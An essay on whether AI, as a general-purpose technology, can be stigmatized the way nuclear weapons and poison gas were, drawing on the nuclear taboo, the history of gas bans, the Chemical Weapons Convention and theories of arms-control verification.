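# Whether stigma can attach to a general-purpose technology

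## The claim and the terms it uses

A stigma is a mark of disgrace that lowers the standing of anyone who makes, owns or uses the marked thing, however useful it is in a particular case. For example, a soldier who uses poison gas disgraces himself and his country, even if the gas lets him capture a trench. Nobody loses standing by using electricity, in war or at home, so it carries no stigma.

According to a common argument about artificial intelligence (AI), some weapons became shameful, but electricity, computing and aviation never did because they were too useful in too many places. On this view, AI resembles those technologies, so people who want to restrain it should target particular uses instead of trying to make AI itself disreputable. If the argument is right, campaigns against AI as such are wasted effort, but if it is wrong, anyone who follows it abandons an approach that might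 have worked.

### General-purpose technologies

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term "general-purpose technology" in 1992. Such a technology is used across most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the sectors that adopt it. Electricity is the standard example. *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023), a study of how electricity changed armies, illustrates these further inventions with the factory, where electric motors could drive individual machines only after toolmakers had improved the machine tools. It also notes that general-purpose technologies tend to produce a word ending in "-ization", such as "computerization", while no such word exists for how aircraft engines changed armies.

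By these marks aviation does not belong on the argument's list. Ding and Dafoe grant that aircraft keep improving and combine well with other technologies, but they judge the range of applications too limited. An aeroplane is better understood as one product of a general-purpose technology, the internal combustion engine. Its history can still show what happens when people try to shame something with great military and civilian value, but it is weaker evidence about technologies like electricity. (Economists have no agreed list. Some recognize only a handful of general-purpose technologies, and one count reaches twenty-eight.)

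A related term, "enabling technology", means a technology that makes other products or weapons work, or work better, without being a weapon itself. An enabling technology need not be general-purpose, though writers on military AI often use the two terms interchangeably. A bombsight, for example, enables a weapon but has no use in most industries.

The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018), part of a US government survey of science and engineering, lists chemical engineering alongside steam engines, electricity and the internet. By that classification, poison gas is one product of a general-purpose technology, so the opening contrast compares a single product of chemistry with the whole of electricity. A fairer comparison would be between gas and a particular electrical device, or between chemistry and electricity. This makes the advice to target narrow uses look better,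 since poison gas could be stigmatized without stigmatizing chemistry. But it also means that coming from a useful technology doesn't protect a product from stigma.

### Norms, taboos and stigma

A norm is a shared expectation about what members of a group should and should not do. A taboo is a norm so strong that people reject breaking it without weighing costs and benefits. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, a history of the revulsion against nuclear weapons, adds three features that help identify a taboo. People see it as protection against danger, they expect dreadful or unknowable consequences if someone breaks it, and they treat even a small breach as a full violation, so using a small nuclear bomb breaks the taboo as surely as using a large one.

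Tannenwald uses "taboo" to mean the belief, not the record of non-use. A weapon or technology can go unused for lack of occasion, money or interest, so non-use alone doesn't show a taboo. She looks for evidence of the belief in how leaders talk, in agreements and institutions, and in changes of policy, as well as in behaviour.

Tannenwald's case also suggests that a useful technology can be stigmatized. In the 1950s Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, expected the world to accept the use of nuclear weapons as soon as people could get hold of them. The US government opposed a taboo because it relied on the weapons for its security. Protest movements, non-nuclear states and the United Nations pressed for one, and in her account a tentative taboo had begun to emerge before the superpowers reached their stalemate in the 1960s.

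The modern idea of stigma comes from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who in 1963 defined it as "an attribute that is deeply discrediting". Sauer and Reveraert (2018), in *The potential stigmatizing effect of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, apply the idea to weapons. They use a later account of how stigma forms, by the sociologists Bruce Link and Jo Phelan. In that account, people label a difference, attach an unflattering stereotype to the label, and separate "us" from "them". The people labelled then lose status and suffer discrimination. This process requires the people doing the labelling to have some power over the people they label.

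Stigma also requires the marked party to share the standard it fails to meet. This condition has been hard to satisfy for nuclear weapons, because someone who sees a weapon as proof of virility feels no disgrace in owning it. Boris Johnson, then mayor of London, wrote in 2015 that giving up Britain's nuclear missiles would signal that the country was becoming "a kind of military capon".

Goffman wrote about stigma attached to persons. Adler-Nissen, in *Stigma Management in International Relations*, extends his account to states and argues that stigmatizing those who break norms helps hold international society together. Most writers on nuclear arms speak of stigmatizing the weapon. Sauer and Reveraert reply that this achieves little unless the shame reaches the possessor, since the aim is to change the possessor's behaviour.

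### The argument as its proponents put it

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2018) wrote that AI seems "much more akin to the internal combustion engine or electricity than a weapon", citing the computer scientist Andrew Ng for the comparison with electricity. A munition damages a target, whereas AI can steer a robot, interpret information or help a commander plan. AI can also do the same task, such as recognizing images, in very different settings, from tagging holiday photographs to sorting drone video for Project Maven, a US military programme.

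He confined his analysis to narrow AI, meaning systems built for one constrained task, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo. In 2018 AI was general-purpose only as a field, because each system had a single purpose. A single large language model now handles a wide range of tasks, so the comparison fits, if anything, better than it did then.

Megan Lamberth and Paul Scharre write in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that a treaty banning all AI would be like 19th-century states declaring "No industrialization". *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), an earlier and fuller paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out that such a pledge would have left unclear whether a civilian railway could carry troops or a factory could make rifles. "No AI" lacks the clarity of "no gas", partly because people disagree about what counts as AI,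 and partly because much military AI does dull work such as predicting when a machine will need maintenance. Lamberth and Scharre would have governments restrict only the applications that look especially harmful. Their model is the restriction on bullets designed to explode inside the body, which did not cover other exploding projectiles.

Horowitz writes about the balance of power, and Lamberth and Scharre write about whether states can agree on limits and keep them. The popular argument borrows their comparison and adds a claim about stigma, which they do not make. Ding and Dafoe complain that people repeat the line "AI is the new electricity" without examining it seriously. Their own examination concerns military strength and does not address whether anyone ever thought less of a person for using electricity.

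Taken apart, the popular argument makes three claims:

- a historical claim, that enabling technologies were never stigmatized;
- an explanation, that they were too useful for a stigma to take hold;
- a prescription, that restraint on AI should rely on use-based restrictions, rules that forbid a purpose or setting and leave the technology otherwise free.

Each claim could be wrong on its own. One well-documented episode of shame around electricity or computers would disprove the historical claim as it stands. The treaty record also supports that claim less than it appears to. Lamberth and Scharre point out that the arms agreements of 1868 to 1936 dealt with bullets, gas, aircraft, submarines and warships, and that none tried to stop the spread of chemistry or the combustion engine. Because governments did not try, the record cannot show whether an attempt would have failed.

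The explanation could be wrong even if the history is right. Electricity may have escaped stigma because nobody could say where it began and ended, which is closer to Lamberth and Scharre's own worry about AI, or because it never horrified enough people. If usefulness protects a technology from stigma, each new application makes AI harder to stigmatize, but if vagueness protects it, a precise definition could remove that protection.

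Tannenwald gives some support to the second possibility. She argues that people had to create the line between nuclear and conventional weapons, then defend it as smaller nuclear bombs blurred it. But those people could point to a physical difference. No difference that clear separates AI from other software, so a line around "AI" would probably be harder to maintain.

Some of the problems with the prescription to "target narrow uses" come from its own advocates. CNAS finds that complete bans on a weapon have generally held better than rules permitting it in some circumstances and forbidding it in others. Limits on aerial bombing and submarine warfare were partial, and they collapsed in wartime. Targeting narrow uses can mean a total ban on one small thing or a partial ban on a large one, and the historical record favours the total ban. Lamberth and Scharre, who accept the comparison with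 electricity, also consider controlling the specialized chips that developers need to train the largest models, because those models come with dangerous abilities built in. Such controls would restrict what a system can do before anyone has chosen a use for it. But the prescription could be right even if the history and the explanation were both wrong. If people did once shun electricity, a ban on one application might still be the easiest rule to write and enforce.

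### What a stigma can attach to

The popular argument offers a choice between AI as a whole and particular uses of AI. A stigma has more possible targets than that:

- An object, such as the anti-personnel landmine. An article on E-International Relations, an academic website, describes how states have framed landmines and other banned weapons as evil in themselves, so that no circumstance excuses them.
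- A use, such as bombing cities, which a person can condemn while accepting that air forces own bombers.
- A technique, such as the genetic modification of crops, where the objection falls on how the breeder made the plant.
- People, firms or states. North Korea carries a stigma for its nuclear weapons, Sauer and Reveraert note, while the five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers escape one.
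- A capability, such as superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. People who want it prohibited object to what such a system could do, whatever its owner intends.

Specifying what a stigma targets can resolve an apparent disagreement. Lamberth and Scharre cite nuclear weapons as proof that military value defeats disarmament, while Tannenwald cites them as proof that a norm can restrain the powerful. Both can be right, because the taboo Tannenwald describes covers using the weapons, especially using them first, and has never covered possessing them. Governments kept weapons they valued enormously but lost much of their freedom to use them. A technology as useful as AI might go the same way, with some of its uses stigmatized while its makers remain respected.

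### Stigma, law, fear and dislike

Restraint has other sources, and people often mistake them for stigma. Law is the easiest to separate from it. The Hague Declaration of 1899 banned expanding bullets in war, but police forces now use them widely, as do civilians for self-defence, because the bullets are less likely to pass through one person and hit another. A police officer does not lose standing by loading them. Stigma can also exist without a legal ban. When Tannenwald wrote in 2005, no treaty explicitly prohibited the use of nuclear weapons, though the taboo was already decades old. A 2017 treaty does prohibit it, but only for the states that join.

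Fear of retaliation is harder to tell apart from stigma, because either may keep an army from using a weapon. CNAS argues that fear of reprisal, not international disapproval, restrains armies in the heat of war. Tannenwald disagrees, at least about nuclear weapons, and holds that the taboo restrained leaders even where deterrence did not operate. The cases that help distinguish fear from stigma are those in which the other side could not retaliate.

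Shame and prudence are sometimes hard to separate as motives for giving up a weapon. In the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-toothed bayonet after reports that British and French troops would torture and kill any German soldier they found carrying one. The enemy's disgust made the bayonet dangerous to its owner, so it is hard to say whether the German army withdrew it out of shame or prudence.

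Stigma is a negative judgement of the people who use a technology, whereas dislike is directed at the technology itself. Someone can find chatbots irritating and think no worse of a colleague who uses one. A better product or a lower price may win that person over, but a product's merits do little to remove a stigma. Researchers looking for stigma therefore have to ask people what they think of a technology's users, because asking whether they approve of the technology measures dislike.

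## What makes a weapon open to stigma

About 86 per cent of Americans surveyed shortly after the Second World War approved of the atomic bombing of Japan. By 1994, Tannenwald reports, approval had fallen to slightly more than half, though a decline in anti-Japanese racism may explain part of the drop. Scholars disagree about how a weapon becomes stigmatized. Some argue that people create a stigma through politics, and that the stigma then limits what governments will do. Others argue that governments weigh how useful a weapon is against how horrible it seems, and mostly give up the ones they can do without. If the second account is right, AI's usefulness will largely protect it, but under the first, that protection depends on how people come to see AI.

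### How the nuclear taboo formed

In 1945 people had two precedents for thinking about the atomic bomb, city bombing and poison gas. The US Air Force treated the bomb as an extension of the city bombing it was already doing. A group of atomic scientists hoped it would go unused, like poison gas, which armies had used in the First World War but not in the Second. American officials worried about the comparison with poison gas. When reports of radiation deaths came in from Japan, the War Department and General Leslie Groves, head of the project that built the bomb, played down the evidence.

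Tannenwald argues that stigmatizing an object begins with putting it in a separate category from similar objects. President Truman helped set atomic bombs apart by refusing to let the armed forces have custody of them and putting them under a civilian commission in 1946. In 1948, a United Nations commission defined "weapons of mass destruction" as atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, along with any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. The commission grouped these weapons by the scale of the harm they do, even though they work in very different ways.

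She then describes four pressures that turned the category into a taboo. The first came from the public. Hydrogen bomb tests scattered fallout around the world, radioactive strontium turned up in milk products, and protesters taught people to see the bomb as more like a poison than a large explosive. By the mid-1950s, most Americans told pollsters that their country should not use nuclear weapons first. The second was rivalry with the Soviet Union, which had the larger conventional army and so promoted a ban that would weaken the United States more. The third came from individual leaders. Truman halted further atomic bombing the day after Nagasaki and told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was "too horrible". The fourth was repetition, as each crisis that passed without a nuclear strike made it harder to justify one in the next crisis.

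The Eisenhower administration tried to undo the taboo on nuclear weapons. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told colleagues in October 1953 that "somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo". The government wrote nuclear weapons into its military plans as ordinary munitions, and Dulles argued in public that the newer, smaller bombs could spare civilians. By 1957 he conceded that world opinion was not ready to accept their use. Neither he nor Eisenhower shared the taboo, but both treated it as a real disadvantage of using the weapons. So a stigma can restrain leaders who don't share it if they need the goodwill of people who do.

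In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Tannenwald looks for the taboo's effect in wars where the enemy could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States used no nuclear weapons in Vietnam or against Iraq in 1991, Britain used none in the Falklands, and the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using any. She argues that a small nuclear weapon would have been militarily useful in the Iraqi desert and would have killed few civilians. She also argues that no explanation of this record works without the taboo, because norms "shape realms of possibility" and so make some options less likely. She doesn't claim that the taboo explains most of the record, and she allows for luck.

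### Military value against horribleness

According to Lamberth and Scharre, whether states want to restrict a weapon depends on how its military value compares with its "horribleness", which can mean the suffering it causes, its failure to spare civilians, or its threat to military or political stability. Their ability to restrict it depends on a clear rule, armed forces able to follow it, a way to check on rivals, and a small enough number of countries that have to agree.

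Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable. Bullets that leave glass shards in the body, where X-rays cannot find them, are easy to give up because they cause extra suffering and offer armies no special advantage. The comparison between gas and nuclear weapons is harder, and they treat it as the best illustration of their view. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than gas, yet states have outlawed gas and kept nuclear arsenals because nuclear weapons have a political effect that nothing else can match.

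They also doubt that shame restrains states in wartime. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always followed, and concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare".

Someone who takes this view has a good explanation for why nuclear powers have fought wars without using nuclear weapons. In each war, the nuclear power either had strong conventional forces or was fighting for something less than its survival, so it gave up little by holding back. The taboo has never been tested in a case where only a nuclear weapon could save its owner from destruction. Tannenwald nearly concedes this when she writes that nuclear use has become unthinkable for almost every purpose except "last resort".

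Her best reply is that politics helps to determine both how terrible a weapon seems and how much military value it has. The firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 killed 80,000 to 100,000 people, at least as many as died immediately at Hiroshima, but incendiary bombs never acquired a comparable taboo. Military value was not fixed either. In 1958 General James Gavin predicted that low cost, effectiveness and ease of handling would make nuclear weapons conventional. By those measures, their value was rising while the taboo formed. The taboo then reduced that value, because a weapon is less useful if using it drives away allies. Dulles warned that a country using nuclear weapons in a local war would look as ruthless as Germany once had.

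Lamberth and Scharre allow for this, since they write of *perceived* value and *perceived* horribleness. The two accounts are compatible if one explains how the weights change and the other explains how far they can change. That would explain why the nuclear taboo covers use and not possession. Conventional weapons could replace the bomb on the battlefield, but governments had no substitute for it as a deterrent. A stigma on another very useful technology would probably attach first to the uses that have substitutes.

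If the only evidence that a weapon had little value is that states gave it up, the weighing account can't be proved wrong. Germany first used gas hoping it would win the war, so the weapon's low value was not obvious beforehand. A fair test has to be based on what armies thought of a weapon before states renounced it.

### An experiment on weapon categories

Both accounts leave open what ordinary people react to when they recoil from a weapon. It might be the deaths they expect, or it might be the kind of weapon. Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, separated the two with a conjoint experiment, a survey in which researchers vary several features of a choice at random and measure the effect of each. In January 2023 they asked 1,046 American adults to imagine that Japan was at war with China and Russia and that the United States might bomb an enemy munitions factory. They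 varied four things:

- the target, Chinese or Russian;
- the weapon, which could be nuclear, chemical, biological, cluster, conventional or cyber;
- the chance of success, 65 or 95 per cent;
- the number of people killed, given as "some", "many" or "a massive amount".

Each person saw ten pairs of strikes, rated every strike from 1 (strong disapproval) to 5 (strong approval), and chose one from each pair. A conventional strike on a Russian factory with a 65 per cent chance of success and "some" deaths scored about 2.8. Changing one feature at a time moved the score as follows.

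| Change to the strike | Change in approval |
|---|---|
| Cyber instead of conventional | +0.06 |
| Cluster munitions instead of conventional | −0.24 |
| Chemical instead of conventional | −0.73 |
| Biological instead of conventional | −0.76 |
| Nuclear instead of conventional | −0.91 |
| 95 instead of 65 per cent chance of success | +0.18 |
| "Many" deaths instead of "some" | −0.33 |
| "A massive amount" instead of "some" | −0.57 |

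The small advantage of cyber weapons in these ratings could be due to chance. The gap between the three weapons of mass destruction and the rest exceeds half a standard deviation, a medium to large effect that could not be due to chance. Nuclear weapons fall only 0.14 standard deviations below chemical ones. People also gave up effectiveness to avoid using nuclear weapons. When offered a nuclear strike with a 95 per cent chance of success or another kind of strike with a 65 per cent chance, they chose the non-nuclear strike 76 per cent of the time.

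Allison and colleagues call casualties the strongest influence, and the respondents thought so too. 71 per cent of them called the number of deaths very important, while 58 per cent said the same of the type of weapon. But approval ratings fell more when the weapon changed from conventional to nuclear than when the deaths rose from "some" to "a massive amount".

It is less certain how much of this is moral revulsion. Going from "some" deaths to "a massive amount" lowered the rating of a conventional strike by about 0.7 points but that of a nuclear strike by only 0.3. Respondents may have assumed that any nuclear strike kills enormous numbers and discounted the death toll given in the survey, in which case their reaction to the weapon partly reflected the deaths they expected. Fear of a counterattack seems a weaker explanation, since about 87 per cent expected one after a conventional strike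 and about 88 per cent after a chemical one. But the survey didn't measure how severe they thought it would be.

Earlier experiments found much less aversion. In one, by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, most Americans backed a nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers. Allison and colleagues suggest that their own respondents were more reluctant partly because they had several other weapons to choose from, and partly because China and Russia could strike back with nuclear weapons. The first reason fits the weighing account, because it is easier to condemn a weapon when there is a substitute. Their respondents were Americans from an online panel, and they rated strikes, not the leaders who would order them. The results therefore show an aversion that a stigma could build on, but do not show whether the user of the weapon would lose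 standing.

### A technology without a category

If people judge weapons by category, they can stigmatize a technology only if it belongs to a category they recognize. The experiment included no AI weapon. Respondents would probably have judged an AI-guided missile as a missile, and they might have liked it better if the guidance made it more accurate. Allison and colleagues expect the trade-off between a weapon's precision and its usability to matter more as armies add AI targeting to conventional weapons. Cyber weapons, which also consist of software and leave no distinctive wound, are the nearest comparison in the survey, and respondents objected to them least.

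A treaty alone doesn't put a weapon in a stigmatized category. Most countries, though not the United States, have banned cluster munitions. Yet fewer than a third of the survey respondents strongly supported a ban on them, while more than two-thirds strongly supported banning nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

But people can create a category that has no natural boundary. The term "weapons of mass destruction" grouped biological weapons with nuclear weapons because of their effects. It was at first so loose that Vannevar Bush, the American official who drafted the original wording, later said he had been thinking mainly of biological weapons. Something similar could happen to part of AI if campaigners found a name for a particular harm or ability. The term "artificial intelligence" is too broad for this purpose because it also covers harmless tools such as spam filters.

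### When states can check on each other

A treaty between rivals usually needs more than a shared distaste for a weapon, because each side wants to know whether the other is cheating. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why checking compliance is easy for some technologies and nearly impossible for others. Nearly all technology is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications, and they argue that this matters in two separate ways.

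Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people make it, where they deploy it and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. A battleship has armour and large guns that no cargo ship carries, but an enrichment plant making fuel for power stations can look just like one making fuel for bombs. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two uses are harder to tell apart.

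Integration is how widely a technology is used within the armed forces and the civilian economy. Vaynman and Volpe adapt the idea from economists' work on general-purpose technologies and measure it by the range of a technology's uses and the cost of adopting it. High integration makes inspection dangerous for the inspected country. An inspector who visits a drone factory to check for armed drones also learns about unarmed military drones, the country's capacity to build more in wartime, and its manufacturers' trade secrets.

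Putting the two scales together gives four combinations.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects, with little need for inspection and little risk from it. Example: long-range missiles since about 1970 | Modest prospects. States rely on their own intelligence or limit what inspectors see. Example: warships |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Modest prospects. States need close inspection but can tolerate it. Example: nuclear technology | "Dead zone", where states need close inspection and cannot tolerate it. Example: cyber weapons |

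Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms since the industrial revolution. Some changed position over time, which gave 29 cases. Five fell in the dead zone: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Only biotechnology produced an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. In sixteen cases, the technology was widely used but its military and civilian versions were easy to tell apart, and states limited many of those technologies.

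Technologies whose civilian and military versions became easier or harder to tell apart are better evidence than the totals, because they show what happened when that one thing changed. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze. Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans demanded inspections and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in underground silos while space rockets stood on open pads, and the two sides agreed on limits without inspections. Civilian and military satellite technology became harder to tell apart, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The first talks had stalled well before the end of détente (the easing of tension between the superpowers) in December 1979, which some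 scholars blame for the failures. In June 1979 the same two governments signed a treaty on missiles while making little progress on satellites.

On these scales, a long-range missile belongs in the most favourable position because it is easy to recognize and does one job. An armed drone is a hard case because it can look like a civilian drone, and armies and businesses use drones for many purposes, which puts it in the dead zone. Early drones were easier to tell apart, and states did restrict them. A general AI model is harder still, because the same model can answer a customer's question or help plan an attack, and inspecting the hardware it runs on would not show which it was doing.

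Vaynman and Volpe say much the same of AI. Any sign of military purpose would lie deep in the code, and states would refuse to reveal that code because doing so could expose many other systems. They expect the challenges of controlling military AI to be insurmountable, and suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of capabilities. Other states could see a forbidden act without inspecting anyone's software, though they could respond only after the damage was done. But Lamberth and Scharre point out that a rival could not observe a breach of a rule about AI in nuclear command systems.

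### Why electricity is missing from the data

The theory concerns agreements that states can verify, but a stigma can form without inspections. For example, although civilian chemical plants are hard to tell from military ones, victims and the press can often see a gas attack. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 covered only the use of gas in war, which is the most observable step. A technology in the dead zone may therefore be poorly suited to a treaty and still be open to stigma, as long as outsiders can learn that someone has used it in the condemned way. If an AI system runs inside a headquarters, outsiders may learn of such use only through a leak.

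A second limit, which bears on the popular argument about electricity, is that Vaynman and Volpe leave out technologies that are neither weapons nor weapon platforms, including electricity, semiconductors, combustion engines and high-performance computers. They note that all four would count as widely used, with military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart, and that no international agreement has limited them. Including them would have made the theory look stronger, but states had little to gain from restraining one another and often gained from competing, which is partly why Vaynman and Volpe left them out.

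Governments never tried to ban electricity, then, because they had little reason to. The absence of a ban is therefore a poor guide to AI if governments come to see a rival's AI as a danger in itself. They have already begun to treat some computing hardware that way. Lamberth and Scharre note that the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Although this was one country's attempt to hold back another rather than an agreement on mutual restraint, it shows that governments can restrict a widely useful technology. The gloomy forecast for AI also calls for caution, because it applies a pattern found among weapons to an enabling technology, which would not qualify for the dataset either.

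### A checklist

The evidence on weapons suggests that a technology is more open to stigma when it has these features:

- **A nameable category.** People can say in a word or two what they object to.
- **A vivid harm.** The damage is easy to picture, as fallout in milk was.
- **A clear line.** Outsiders can tell whether someone has crossed it.
- **Replaceable usefulness.** Whoever gives the thing up can do the job another way.
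- **An older prohibition to build on.** Ancient rules against poison helped to produce the bans on chemical and biological weapons, and the landmine ban probably made the one on cluster munitions possible.

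## Poison gas and the chemical industry

Chlorine is used to disinfect drinking water and to make plastics and medicines. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, the German army released it from cylinders and let the wind carry it into the French lines. Most of the world now regards gas warfare as a disgrace, but the firms that make chlorine are respectable businesses. Gas is the model case of a stigma that applies to one use of a technology but not to others. The political scientist Richard Price, who wrote the best-known history of this stigma, argues that it depended a good deal on luck.

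### How gas became disgraceful

People considered poison disgraceful long before the chemical industry existed. Moon (2008), in *The development of the norm against the use of poison*, traces the norm against chemical weapons to this older stigma. In military manuals, poisoning was the act of a criminal, not a soldier, because a poisoner kills by treachery and out of sight. Price notes in *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (1995) that when governments met at The Hague in 1899 to write rules for war, they banned poison without real discussion.

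The same conference banned projectiles for spreading "asphyxiating or deleterious gases", though no army had developed one yet. Price and Tannenwald write in *Norms and Deterrence* that the delegates accepted this ban largely because they thought it unimportant. The United States rejected it, and one member of its delegation noticed a tendency to "attach odium" to the American position.

The declaration mentioned only projectiles, so Germany could argue that gas from cylinders did not break it. The Germans also argued that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers to bits with artillery. Britain and France soon used gas too, but both at first forbade shells filled with phosgene, a deadlier gas. The French gave way only when the battle of Verdun looked critical in February 1916. As soldiers grew used to gas and gas masks, many grudgingly accepted the weapon as part of modern war. In 1926 the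 American Legion, a veterans' organization, called gas "one of the most humane weapons of warfare" (quoted in Price 2013, *The World's Red Line*).

The chemical industry inadvertently helped to stop this acceptance from spreading. After the war, chemical firms in the United States and Britain wanted tariffs, and the armies' gas departments wanted to survive, so both exaggerated what gas could do. In 1921 the *New York Times*, drawing on reports from the US Chemical Warfare Service, warned in a headline that three drops of a new poison would kill anyone they touched. Opponents of gas were spreading the same fears, so nobody contradicted the campaign until it was too late. The lobbyists had wanted governments to prepare for gas warfare, but the public concluded that governments should ban gas. By 1926 the president of the American Chemical Society was blaming the feeling against gas on "hysteria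 and propaganda".

At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, a committee of experts unanimously advised governments to treat gas like high explosives and forbid its use only against civilians. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, ignored them and pushed through a treaty clause banning gas completely. The treaty never took effect, but diplomats used the clause as the basis for the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Most countries joined the protocol on the condition that they could retaliate against anyone who used gas first. The United States did not join until 1975.

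### How the ban came to justify itself

Each of these agreements built on the one before. The delegates in Washington thought they were merely repeating the Hague declaration and a clause of the Versailles treaty, and the Geneva Protocol then repeated Washington. Price concluded in his 1997 book that the taboo has "increasingly served as its own rationale" (quoted in Edwards and Cacciatori, 2016, *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo*). People now condemn gas because it is illegal, and no longer need to show that it is crueller than shrapnel.

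The excuses of governments that used gas support his argument. Germany argued in 1915 that gas was humane. Neither Italy, which gassed Ethiopians in 1935–36, nor Iraq, which used gas against Iran in the 1980s, made that argument. Iraq denied using gas until the last year of the war, and even then claimed to support the general rule against gas.

The Second World War shows how a tradition of not using a weapon can gain moral support from restraint that came mostly from fear. Germany murdered people with gas in its camps but did not use it on the battlefield, and Price accepts that fear of retaliation was the main reason. Decades later, at a US Senate hearing on Iraq, someone argued that gas must be reprehensible because even Hitler had not used it, and nobody present knew why Germany had held back.

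For much of its history the taboo also depended on who the victims were. The Hague declaration applied only to wars between the countries that had accepted it, which saw themselves as the civilized world. Italy excused its gas attacks on Ethiopia by saying that the country did not deserve the rank of a civilized nation. Western governments ignored reports that Japan was gassing the Chinese, but in 1936 Britain sent diplomats to investigate the mere suggestion that gas might be used in the Spanish Civil War.

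### Whether armies could simply do without it

One objection is that states give up only the weapons they don't need, and that gas was easy to renounce. It depended on the wind, and Price and Tannenwald concede that it was easier to defend against than any other new offensive weapon of its time. A second objection is that armies held back because the enemy had gas too.

Fear of retaliation can't fully explain why states held back from using gas. Japan could not have answered an American gas attack in the Pacific in kind, and an American general, Alden Waitt, called gas the "most promising of all weapons" against soldiers in caves, but the United States still did not use it. The French in Algeria and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan faced no threat of retaliation in kind either. Price and Tannenwald also ask why leaders dreaded gas attacks more than firebombing, which could do as much damage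 and which both sides accepted. They answer that the bans had already set gas apart as a limit that both sides might observe.

The claim that gas was of little use is harder to dismiss. In the Pacific, the Americans could attack caves with flamethrowers and explosives, so they could forgo the advantage of gas and still continue the campaign. Price replies that armies normally improve a new weapon until they find a place for it, and that opposition to gas interrupted this process. The armies of 1939 were badly prepared for gas warfare partly because law and public opinion had discouraged them from preparing. If Price is right, gas was of little use partly because of the stigma.

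The historian Ulf Schmidt, whom Edwards and Cacciatori cite, found that the Allies still came very close to launching large-scale chemical attacks in both Europe and Asia during the Second World War. The taboo seems to have worked more by keeping armies unprepared to use gas than by restraining leaders who were ready to use it. Its effect on leaders is easier to see after 1945, when they could point to a record of non-use.

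### Separating the weapon from the industry

The Geneva Protocol left countries free to make and store gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, forbids them to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons. Its negotiators had to define a chemical weapon without outlawing the chemical industry, so they used the general purpose criterion, which defines a weapon by its intended purpose rather than its substance. (The name is unrelated to the term "general-purpose technology".) Article II counts all toxic chemicals, and the ingredients for making them, as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The types and quantities must also fit the permitted purposes, which include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against gas and domestic policing.

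Thiodiglycol shows how the rule works. Manufacturers use it in inks and textile dyeing, but a single reaction with hydrochloric acid turns it into mustard gas. Under the rule, a drum of it is a chemical weapon if an army bought it to make mustard gas, even if the drum is unopened, but not if an ink factory uses it as a solvent. Quantity matters because it can expose a false claim about purpose. If a small ink company with few customers held hundreds of tonnes of thiodiglycol, there would be reason to doubt that it was all for ink.

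Inspectors can't see intentions, so the convention also lists chemicals in three schedules and sets stricter rules for those with fewer peaceful uses.

| List | Examples | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: few or no peaceful uses | Sarin, mustard gas, ricin | A country may hold at most one tonne in total, for research, medicine or protection |
| Schedule 2: some commercial use, usually in modest amounts | Thiodiglycol | For thiodiglycol, governments declare plants that handle more than 1 tonne a year, and those above 10 tonnes are open to inspection |
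| Schedule 3: large-scale commercial use | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Governments declare plants that make more than 30 tonnes a year, and those above 200 tonnes are open to inspection |

Chlorine is on none of these lists because industry makes it in enormous quantities for peaceful purposes, but it becomes a chemical weapon when someone uses it to choke people. The same rule covers poisons that the negotiators never thought of. In February 2026, five European governments announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had died with epibatidine, a frog toxin that chemists once studied as a painkiller, in his body. Fernando Arias, then head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, replied that the toxin's origin was irrelevant. He explained in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*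 (2026) that any toxic chemical becomes a chemical weapon when someone uses its toxicity to kill or harm people.

The convention is good evidence for people who want to restrict uses of AI, since it bans a purpose and lets the chemical industry carry on. But the ban needed supervision of the technology to be credible, so companies have to report what they make and admit international inspectors. The OPCW's 2027 budget provides for 241 such industry inspections, according to the British *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

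### Why chemistry kept its good name

Fritz Haber, the chemist who directed the attack at Ypres, received the 1918 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his method of making ammonia from nitrogen in the air, which made cheap fertilizer possible. Some scientists from the Allied countries objected to honouring him, but they did not turn against ammonia or chemistry.

Chemistry's enormous value probably protected it from the stigma of poison gas, as the popular argument would predict. But the long-standing disgrace was also attached to the act of poisoning a person, and making dye or fertilizer did not look like that act. Campaigners against gas also never asked anyone to give up chemistry.

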